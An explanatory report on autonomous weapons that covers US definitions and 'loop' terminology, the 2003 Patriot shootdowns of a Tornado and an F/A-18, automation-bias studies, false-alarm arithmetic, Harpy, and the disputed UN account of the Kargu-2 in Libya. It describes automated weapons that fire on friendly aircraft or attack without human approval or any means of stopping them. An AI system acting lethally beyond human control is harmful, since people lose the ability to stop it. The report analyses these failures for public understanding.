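# Autonomous weapons used independently, in swarms and in teams with humans

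## Three ways to use weapons that act on their own

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that missiles that home on enemy radar and systems that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades. The scale of drone use is new. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. People still fly most of them by remote control, but software is taking over parts of the pilots' work.

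Armed forces use weapons with autonomous functions in three main ways: alone, with nobody choosing the particular target; in large numbers, to get past a defence; and in teams, to extend the reach of the people who command them. Telling these uses apart requires looking more closely at the parts of an attack.

### The steps of an attack

Attacking an object involves finding it, identifying it, deciding to strike, striking it, and assessing whether the strike worked. Soldiers call this sequence a "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) also gives the term "detect-to-engage" for the part that ends with the strike. A machine can take over any one of the steps and leave the rest to people, so calling a whole weapon "autonomous" is ambiguous.

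Software already does much of the work of finding and identifying targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles and buildings and track them. Software on board a small drone looks for only a few kinds of object in the camera picture. CSIS calls automatic target recognition of this sort routine in Ukraine.

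At the decision step, software can rank the targets it has found and recommend what to do, while a person makes the choice. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, among the common objections to such tools. If an officer approves a target list without reading it, the software has in effect made the decision. In the strike itself, a machine can choose when to fire and steer the last part of the flight without a radio link (onboard terminal guidance). Assessing the result is harder for the weapon to do, at least when it is a drone that explodes on impact and destroys its own camera. A second drone, or a person watching the second drone's video, has to check the result.

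The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, lists most of these functions. A weapon may search for possible targets, follow and identify them, alert an operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, and still count as only semi-autonomous, as long as a person decides which target to attack. The US distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore depends on only one of the five steps.

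### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department's directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An officer who sends a missile at the tanks beside one bridge has therefore selected the target, while a drone sent to attack any tank of a given model in a given valley selects its own targets.

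The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on technical sophistication. Under this definition, a crude device that dives at any radar signal can be autonomous, but a very advanced missile that flies to one chosen ship is not.

The definition has two versions. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, observed that the 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, since the directive defines an operator as a person. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would write the older version into law.

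Other definitions exist because the people who write them have different aims. Lundgren and Wood sort definitions into two families. The "standard view" is the American one, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. Their main objection to it is that it is too broad. Landmines fit the wording (the US directive has to exclude mines in a separate clause), and so might a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. The "demanding view" is stricter. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and in the same document the Ministry of Defence said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose such a strict definition with that declaration in mind. The ministry has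 since softened the wording.

Their other example of the demanding view comes from the scholars Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who say an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition settles the ethical argument in advance, because international law requires states to review new weapons and no weapon that rewrites its own programming could pass. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Taddeo and Blanchard say only that such a weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules, and a change of internal state can be as small as switching from searching to attacking.

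Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS instead want the definition to cover both drones and the software that assigns their targets because, they argue, the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. They also write that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, meaning one that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to hit it. By the US definition, armies have had autonomous weapons for decades. Both statements can be true, and much of the public argument over whether "killer robots" exist results from this difference in definitions.

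In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition. By November, Lundgren and Wood were reporting that a group of government experts in Geneva had settled on one for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which is close to the US text but adds loss of life. The US wording is more practical for comparing uses in combat because it is based on what people decided and what they left to the machine, which outsiders can sometimes establish without seeing the code.

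### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes where the person stands while the weapon works.

A person *in the loop* must choose or approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service gives the "fire and forget" missile as its example. A soldier chooses a tank, launches the missile, and takes cover while it steers itself to the target. The soldier counts as in the loop because they chose the target, even if they can't call the missile back after launch.

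A person *on the loop* does not choose the targets but can stop the attack. Many defences against missiles and rockets can detect, track and fire at an incoming weapon on their own while an operator watches the screen and can stop the attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of such supervised weapons requires that the operator be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a system that gives the operator only two seconds to stop it would probably not qualify.

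When a person is *out of the loop*, nobody approves the particular attack and nobody can halt it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) cites the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying weapon that waits over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it). The Harpy targets radars. People decide where and when to launch it, and it hits whichever radar it finds.

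The loop terms do not exactly match the American categories. The Congressional Research Service equates autonomous weapons with "out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones, but the directive's glossary also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because the machine selects the target in both cases. US policy does not require a person in the loop, although news reports often say it does. The directive calls for "human judgment over the use of force", and as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note, a commander can exercise that judgment by studying the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

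### Three limits and three modes

Each of the three modes answers a limit that armies run into with weapons that people operate by hand.

A remotely operated drone needs a continuous connection to its operator, which CSIS calls the tether, to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Jamming (radio interference), hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut this connection, after which most drones drift off course or fall. In other cases the connection holds but the operator is too slow, as when many missiles approach a ship at once. Independent operation removes the need for the connection, because no person decides on the particular target after launch or activation. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that run the whole engagement alone from "last mile targeting", in which software finishes an attack after the connection drops. If the pilot had already chosen the target before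 the connection dropped, a person still made the decision, and the US definition would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

An attacker may also have too few weapons to get through a defence. A defence can engage only so many targets in the time it has, so an attacker can try to send more than that, which soldiers call saturation. CSIS counted about 5,300 Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

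In a swarm, the machines exchange information and adjust to one another while they act. In a massed attack, many weapons arrive together, but each acts as it would alone. News reports often call any large group of drones a swarm, whether or not the drones coordinate. Coordination can help the same number of drones hit more targets. Suppose that ten drones attack ten trucks, and that every drone reaches the truck it picks. If each picks at random, they will hit between six and seven different trucks on average, because some trucks attract two or three drones and others none. If the drones can tell one another which trucks they have taken, they can hit all ten. However, a swarm needs working links between its members, and an enemy can jam those too.

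The third limit is people, perhaps the least obvious one because drones are supposed to save manpower. CSIS counts three to six people on a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission with a single first-person-view drone, which is flown through goggles showing its camera picture: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Using more drones this way requires more crews. Human-machine teaming tries to reverse the ratio by dividing one task between people and partly autonomous machines, with the people directing. It can also keep people further from danger. After Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft, which CSIS cites as an argument for sending machines forward first. CSIS argues that the US military needs common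 software to direct drones of every make and should start experimenting with autonomy now. It uses these figures to support its case, but its basic complaint about crews is hard to dispute.

The modes overlap in practice. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch this looks semi-autonomous, because a commander has approved a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, it is no longer clear that any person selected the ones they hit, and Tan finds no answer in the directive. The same drones would be a supervised weapon if they had a working video link and an operator who could stop each dive. If the operator also divided the area among the drones and moved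 them during the attack, it would be human-machine teaming as well.

### Control and reliability

Tan's swarm can fail in two different ways. The first is a control problem, in which people cannot direct, understand or stop what the weapon does. For example, the drones might find and destroy the scattered tanks as designed, even though the crews had begun to surrender, because the commander had no way to call off the attack. The second is a reliability problem, in which the weapon does not do what its designers built it to do, or does so only in the conditions in which they tested it. For example, the commander might have a perfect link and a stop button, but the recognition software, which its developers tested on clean tanks in summer, might miss muddy ones under nets.

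The U.S. Department of Defense makes much the same distinction in its principles for military AI. The "Reliable" principle calls for testing within well-defined uses, and the "Governable" principle calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither replaces the other, because more testing will not let a commander stop a drone that has lost its link, and an off switch will not help software recognise a tank. Solving one problem can also worsen the other. An operator's command to halt an attack usually travels over the same radio link that an enemy tries to jam, so a weapon that no longer needs the link often cannot be stopped by its operator. Safety then depends on how well the weapon performs unsupervised.

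How well a weapon must perform is a matter of judgment, as the directive acknowledges. Under the directive, designers should reduce the risk of unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to hit) to "acceptable levels". The directive adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could reach that only by never attacking anything.

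## Patriot air defence in automatic mode, Iraq 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a missile system that defends against aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American investigators examined both cases. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who had warned about Patriot's automatic mode eleven years earlier, later wrote a long account of what went wrong. Patriot is probably the best-documented case of a weapon that its owners allowed to act faster than people can judge.

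### Two minutes of warning

Armies automate missile defence because they have so little time to respond. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the Patriot crew there knew it would have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail", General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said afterwards. In that time, the crew or the system has to work out what the radar has found, where it is going and whether to fire, and the interceptor has to reach it. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the details of such an engagement are too complex and too quick for people to take part in directly.

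Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how Patriot works. A radar detects and identifies objects and sends the data to a control-station computer, which manages the launch. The missile flies towards a point the computer calculated before firing, receives corrections by radio, and uses its own radar for the last part of the flight.

The computer's most important job is to classify each track, the term for an object the radar follows. It compares the track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. It also sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (a person is "in the loop"), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (the person is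 "on the loop").

According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for those conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

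The Army changed its mind about automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews switched to it to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very pleased with the result, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Patriot may have performed worse than the Army thought. The military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later put the rate at 9%, according to NBC News Clone's copy of a 2004 news report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

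### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence. They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator instantly.

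The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

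The identification check failed for two reasons. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to think that the battery could not identify them. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no access to data on the wider airspace, which might have shown that the track was a friendly aircraft.

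The Army had trained the Patriot crew "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Patriot crew could have died if they had waited and the track had been a real missile.

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command blamed the aircraft's failed transponder. That is fair to the crew, who had followed their rules, but it reduces the accident to a single fault on the British aircraft, when five of the eight factors the British identified concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. According to the British account, people decided to launch, but almost everything they knew about the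 track came from the Patriot system.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, they kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still classify and select targets, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. In his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. Hawley gives this sequence:

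1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post, who wanted only to prepare, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired.
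5. Near the predicted intercept point the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and found White's aircraft.

White died. If Hawley is right, nobody at the command post intended to attack anything, but because of the safeguard that commanders had added ten days earlier, the order also allowed the system to fire.

Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that, according to the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". The article then says that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the wording quoted by NBC News Clone, which is closer to Hawley's version, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles went up, and somebody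 had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. These statements may both be true if Central Command rejected the board's advice.

The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed to the crews. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles. Two radars that agree are better evidence than one only if their errors are independent, and here the second radar may have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm.

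### Trust, training and nominal supervision

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, named three failings. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating method was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control.

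Hawley agrees about trust but is much less hopeful about operators. In early 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. They lose the habit of controlling a system that usually runs itself, notice problems late, and then have to rebuild their understanding of the situation under time pressure. The Army's training made this worse by rewarding rote drills and focusing on certifying crews rather than building their skills.

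US air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice a person sitting at the console was enough to satisfy the requirement. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be in effect fully automated. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job.

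*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the people who bought and wrote the software. Raytheon and the Army settled the design first and tested it with soldiers last, when changes had become too expensive. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery that had locked on to the aircraft, but killed no one. The study argues that even experienced crews would have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on.

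The Defense Science Board's remedy of more operator control helps only if operators can check the computer's output independently. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of the means to do this even before the engagement began.

### Automation bias in experiments

Hawley describes a case of automation bias, in which people trust a machine without checking it. This can lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a false warning, as the Patriot crews did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for air defence, a more accurate computer may make its crew less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

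Their own experiment resembles a very simple version of the Patriot crew's job. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, from a source described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and civilians 23%. Both groups were most easily swayed by an AI described as extensively tested.

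Kahn and colleagues read this as some evidence that military education makes people less prone to the bias. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, who did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference in skill may explain part of the gap in bias. The cadets were also under little pressure. They typically finished in 12 minutes, received a small amount of course credit, and faced no real danger.

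Less reassuringly, in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, advice from an aggressive or a cautious AI shifted the choices that cadets playing drone operators made in hard cases, when weighing an attack against the risk to bystanders. In the two simulations of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 20%. They were more willing to drop a judgement that someone was an enemy than one that someone was a civilian ally, so the bias may be weaker when a machine urges people to kill. That would not have helped White, because his aircraft appeared to the crews as an unmanned missile.

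Tiredness, probably familiar to the bored crews Hawley described, also seems to matter. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible underwater threats. The software did not improve detection when people were alert, and when they were tired they became more confident in their false alarms.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues write that when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* adds that confusing displays helped to mislead the crew, and that a track number the computer reassigned without notice may have done so too.

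### Why most alarms can be false

How much a crew should trust an alarm depends on both the system's accuracy and the share of tracked objects that are hostile. Suppose that one object in 1,000 is hostile and that the system is 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 objects, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 friendly ones. Only about 9% of the 1,098 alarms would be real, and a crew that fired at every alarm would fire at about ten friendly objects for every hostile one.

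If half of all tracks were hostile, as in a massive missile attack, the same error rates would mean that 99% of alarms were real. This is essentially Hawley's point about Safeguard. Whether a crew should trust the software therefore depends partly on the share of tracks that are hostile, which varies from war to war.

The Iraq war was much closer to the first case. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, and gave the ratio as 4,000 friendly to one enemy. If friendly and enemy tracks appeared in that ratio, only about 2% of the alarms in the example would be real.

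Patriot did far better than this. Nine of its eleven engagements were against real missiles, so its rate of fatal errors was closer to one per 20,000 flights than one per 100. But about 60 batteries were watching those flights, which the panel estimated gave Patriot millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

A working IFF would also reduce false alarms. If it cleared nine out of ten of the wrongly flagged friends in the first example, and no enemy could fake a reply, false alarms would fall from 999 to about 100 and half of the remaining alarms would be real. This requires IFF failures to be independent of classification errors, but the missing IFF reply was one reason the Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile.

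### Lives saved, and changes after 2003

Automatic defence also saves lives. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles killed anyone or caused any damage. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reported no American or Qatari casualties from the 2025 attack on Al Udeid, although the crews there expected it and knew which way to point their launchers.

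Failing to fire can kill more people than firing by mistake. In 1991 a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times as many people as Patriot killed by mistake in 2003. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction but did not hurry to install it, because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

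Such accidents also happen under slower, more human control. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets returning to their carrier and hit one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the captain's team could not restore it. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, which would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each target, but he objects to using that mode everywhere else.

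The first change after White's death came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations. It barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected the pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

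Some later fixes addressed the specific failures of 2003. The Royal Air Force's commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground or air controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions and used cases like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's classifications.

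Hawley thinks the most important change may be the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had mastered this one. He reports that crews still make mistakes like those of 2003 in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the script.

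## Loitering weapons that find their own targets: Harpy and the Kargu-2 report from Libya

A Patriot crew sits near its weapon and can at least try to stop it, but some other weapons fly off to look for a target, and the people who launch them may not know what they will hit. The Israeli loitering munition Harpy is designed to work this way, and its maker advertises it as such. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that a small Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya in a similar way. This led to headlines such as Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, though the evidence was much weaker than they implied.

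### Homing and searching

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the history of weapons with autonomous functions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He uses the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In practice, a semi-autonomous weapon homes in on a target that someone has already found, while an autonomous weapon searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored description.

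Homing weapons date back to the Second World War. In May 1943 Allied aircraft began using Fido, a torpedo that detected German submarines with underwater microphones and steered towards the sound. A radar-guided glide bomb for attacking ships followed in 1945, and a heat-seeking air-to-air missile was first used in combat in 1958.

The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is close to being fully autonomous. It opens above a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which selects its own vehicle using laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the group and the munitions cover only about 15 acres.

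Searching weapons cover a far larger area or wait far longer. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that listened for Soviet submarines and would have released a torpedo if it detected one. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. Finding the target was harder for an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, from the early 1980s, because the ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived. The missile therefore searched the area that the ship could have reached. A ship sailing at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour and within 30 after an hour, which quadruples the area to search.

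After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to find missile launchers that drove away after firing. It could search 62 square miles, more than 2,600 times the area a CBU-105 covers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought it too likely to hit the wrong target, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would also have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

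Work takes this history as evidence of American caution, a fair reading of the LOCAAS case. He also writes that weapons with autonomous functions have proven "effective, reliable, and safe in combat". The Patriot deaths are evidence against that claim, and his examples of weapons that search for targets offer little support for it, because CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk were never used in combat and LOCAAS never entered service.

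### Why Harpy waits

An air-defence battery needs radar to find aircraft, but the radar's signal also gives away its position. From the 1960s the United States used missiles that followed such signals to their source. Defenders responded by putting radars on vehicles, switching them on only briefly, and then moving them. Once the crew turns the radar off, such a missile has little to guide it.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. A launcher on land or on a ship sends it towards an area where radars may be hidden. It can circle there for up to nine hours, according to a 2021 article from the technology news site The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). When its seeker detects an air-defence radar, Harpy dives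 into it. IAI says that operators can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location", so the weapon itself searches for the target. In the brochure *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

A radar crew that switches on its radar may attract a Harpy, but with the radar off the crew cannot guide its missiles and enemy aircraft can pass. Harpy can therefore suppress air defenses without hitting anything. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* contrasts it with faster anti-radar missiles, whose speed and direction of approach are predictable, and describes it as threatening radars for its whole mission. Independence helps because a radar may transmit only briefly, far behind the front, and waiting for a distant operator's permission could mean missing the chance to strike.

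A weapon that attacks on its own is also easier to justify if it looks for only one kind of target. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. If nearly every signal that Harpy's seeker accepts comes from an enemy air-defence radar, false alarms should be rare, even with an imperfect seeker. Patriot's crews, by contrast, faced thousands of friendly flights for every hostile missile.

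But how narrow the target class is depends on the designers and users. IAI advertises "wide RF coverage" (the range of radio frequencies the seeker can detect) and effectiveness against many air-defence systems. This breadth is useful to a buyer who faces several kinds of radar, but it could also let in more signals from sources that nobody meant to attack. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were similarly too broad, and the Tornado fit them.

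A radar signal also contains no information about the radar's surroundings. The radar might stand in an empty desert or beside a block of flats. Its crew might be about to surrender, or civilian technicians might be repairing it. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and a seeker that detects only radio emissions cannot do this. So the people who launch Harpy have to make that judgment in advance, for every place and time it might find a radar.

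In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC raised the same concern about autonomous weapons in general, because their users do not choose the exact time or place of an attack. It added that armies mostly used these weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The case for Harpy is good under those conditions but weaker if its search area includes towns.

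### What the UN panel wrote

In 2019 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the Libyan capital. Turkey sent weapons and military advisers to the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, which announced a counter-offensive on 27 March 2020. The Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone made by the state-owned company STM. One soldier can carry it, and it attacks by diving at people or vehicles with an explosive charge.

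The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) covers the war in 548 pages, but the claim that made news takes up only two sentences. In the first, the panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" describes a remotely piloted drone at least as well as an autonomous one.

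The panel also put "other loitering munitions" in the same category as the Kargu-2. This is too broad. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 such weapons, most of which their makers advertise as requiring an operator to authorise each strike.

The panel then wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. A drone that does not require a link may still have one. The words could also describe a homing weapon, whose operator picks a target on the screen and then loses the connection. The phrase that follows, "fire, forget and find", is the best support for a more autonomous reading. With an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, the soldier finds the target before firing. The panel's phrase puts "find" last, which suggests that the weapon does the searching. But the panel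 called this a "capability", which does not prove that anyone used it.

Many readers also misunderstood the panel's statement about casualties. The Verge's article says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, and George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) says that the Kargu-2 contributed to casualties. In the panel's text, "These suffered significant casualties" directly follows a mention of the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system. The sentence goes on to describe Pantsirs that used cameras instead of radar to avoid jamming, so the "casualties" were almost certainly lost Pantsirs. The American public radio station WRVO (2021) noted that the panel did not explicitly say that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

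Even the date is uncertain. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and other reports place the Kargu-2's likely use in March 2020, but the panel gave no date for the attacks. It wrote that they came after the breakout from Tripoli, and its table of arms deliveries lists 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave one list of sources for its whole account of how the fighting changed: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. It did not say which of these supported the claim about data links. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative*, a French commentary, argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, the panel could hardly have known that they flew with full autonomy.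 A well-placed source could have told the panel, but readers cannot check this.

The panel also had little reason to find out who chose the targets. Its job was to monitor an arms embargo, which Turkey broke by delivering the drone either way. The same table lists a Harpy, which the panel had identified seven weeks before the Kargu-2, but does not name the state responsible. The Harpy's maker openly calls it fully autonomous, and it had apparently reached the same war, but the headlines were about the Kargu-2.

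### Denials and a new description

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, as The EurAsian Times reported, citing Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that people also control the flight to the target and that Turkey never attacks a target it cannot identify with complete certainty. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." Demir's denial was therefore about how Turkey uses the drone, and left open what the drone could do.

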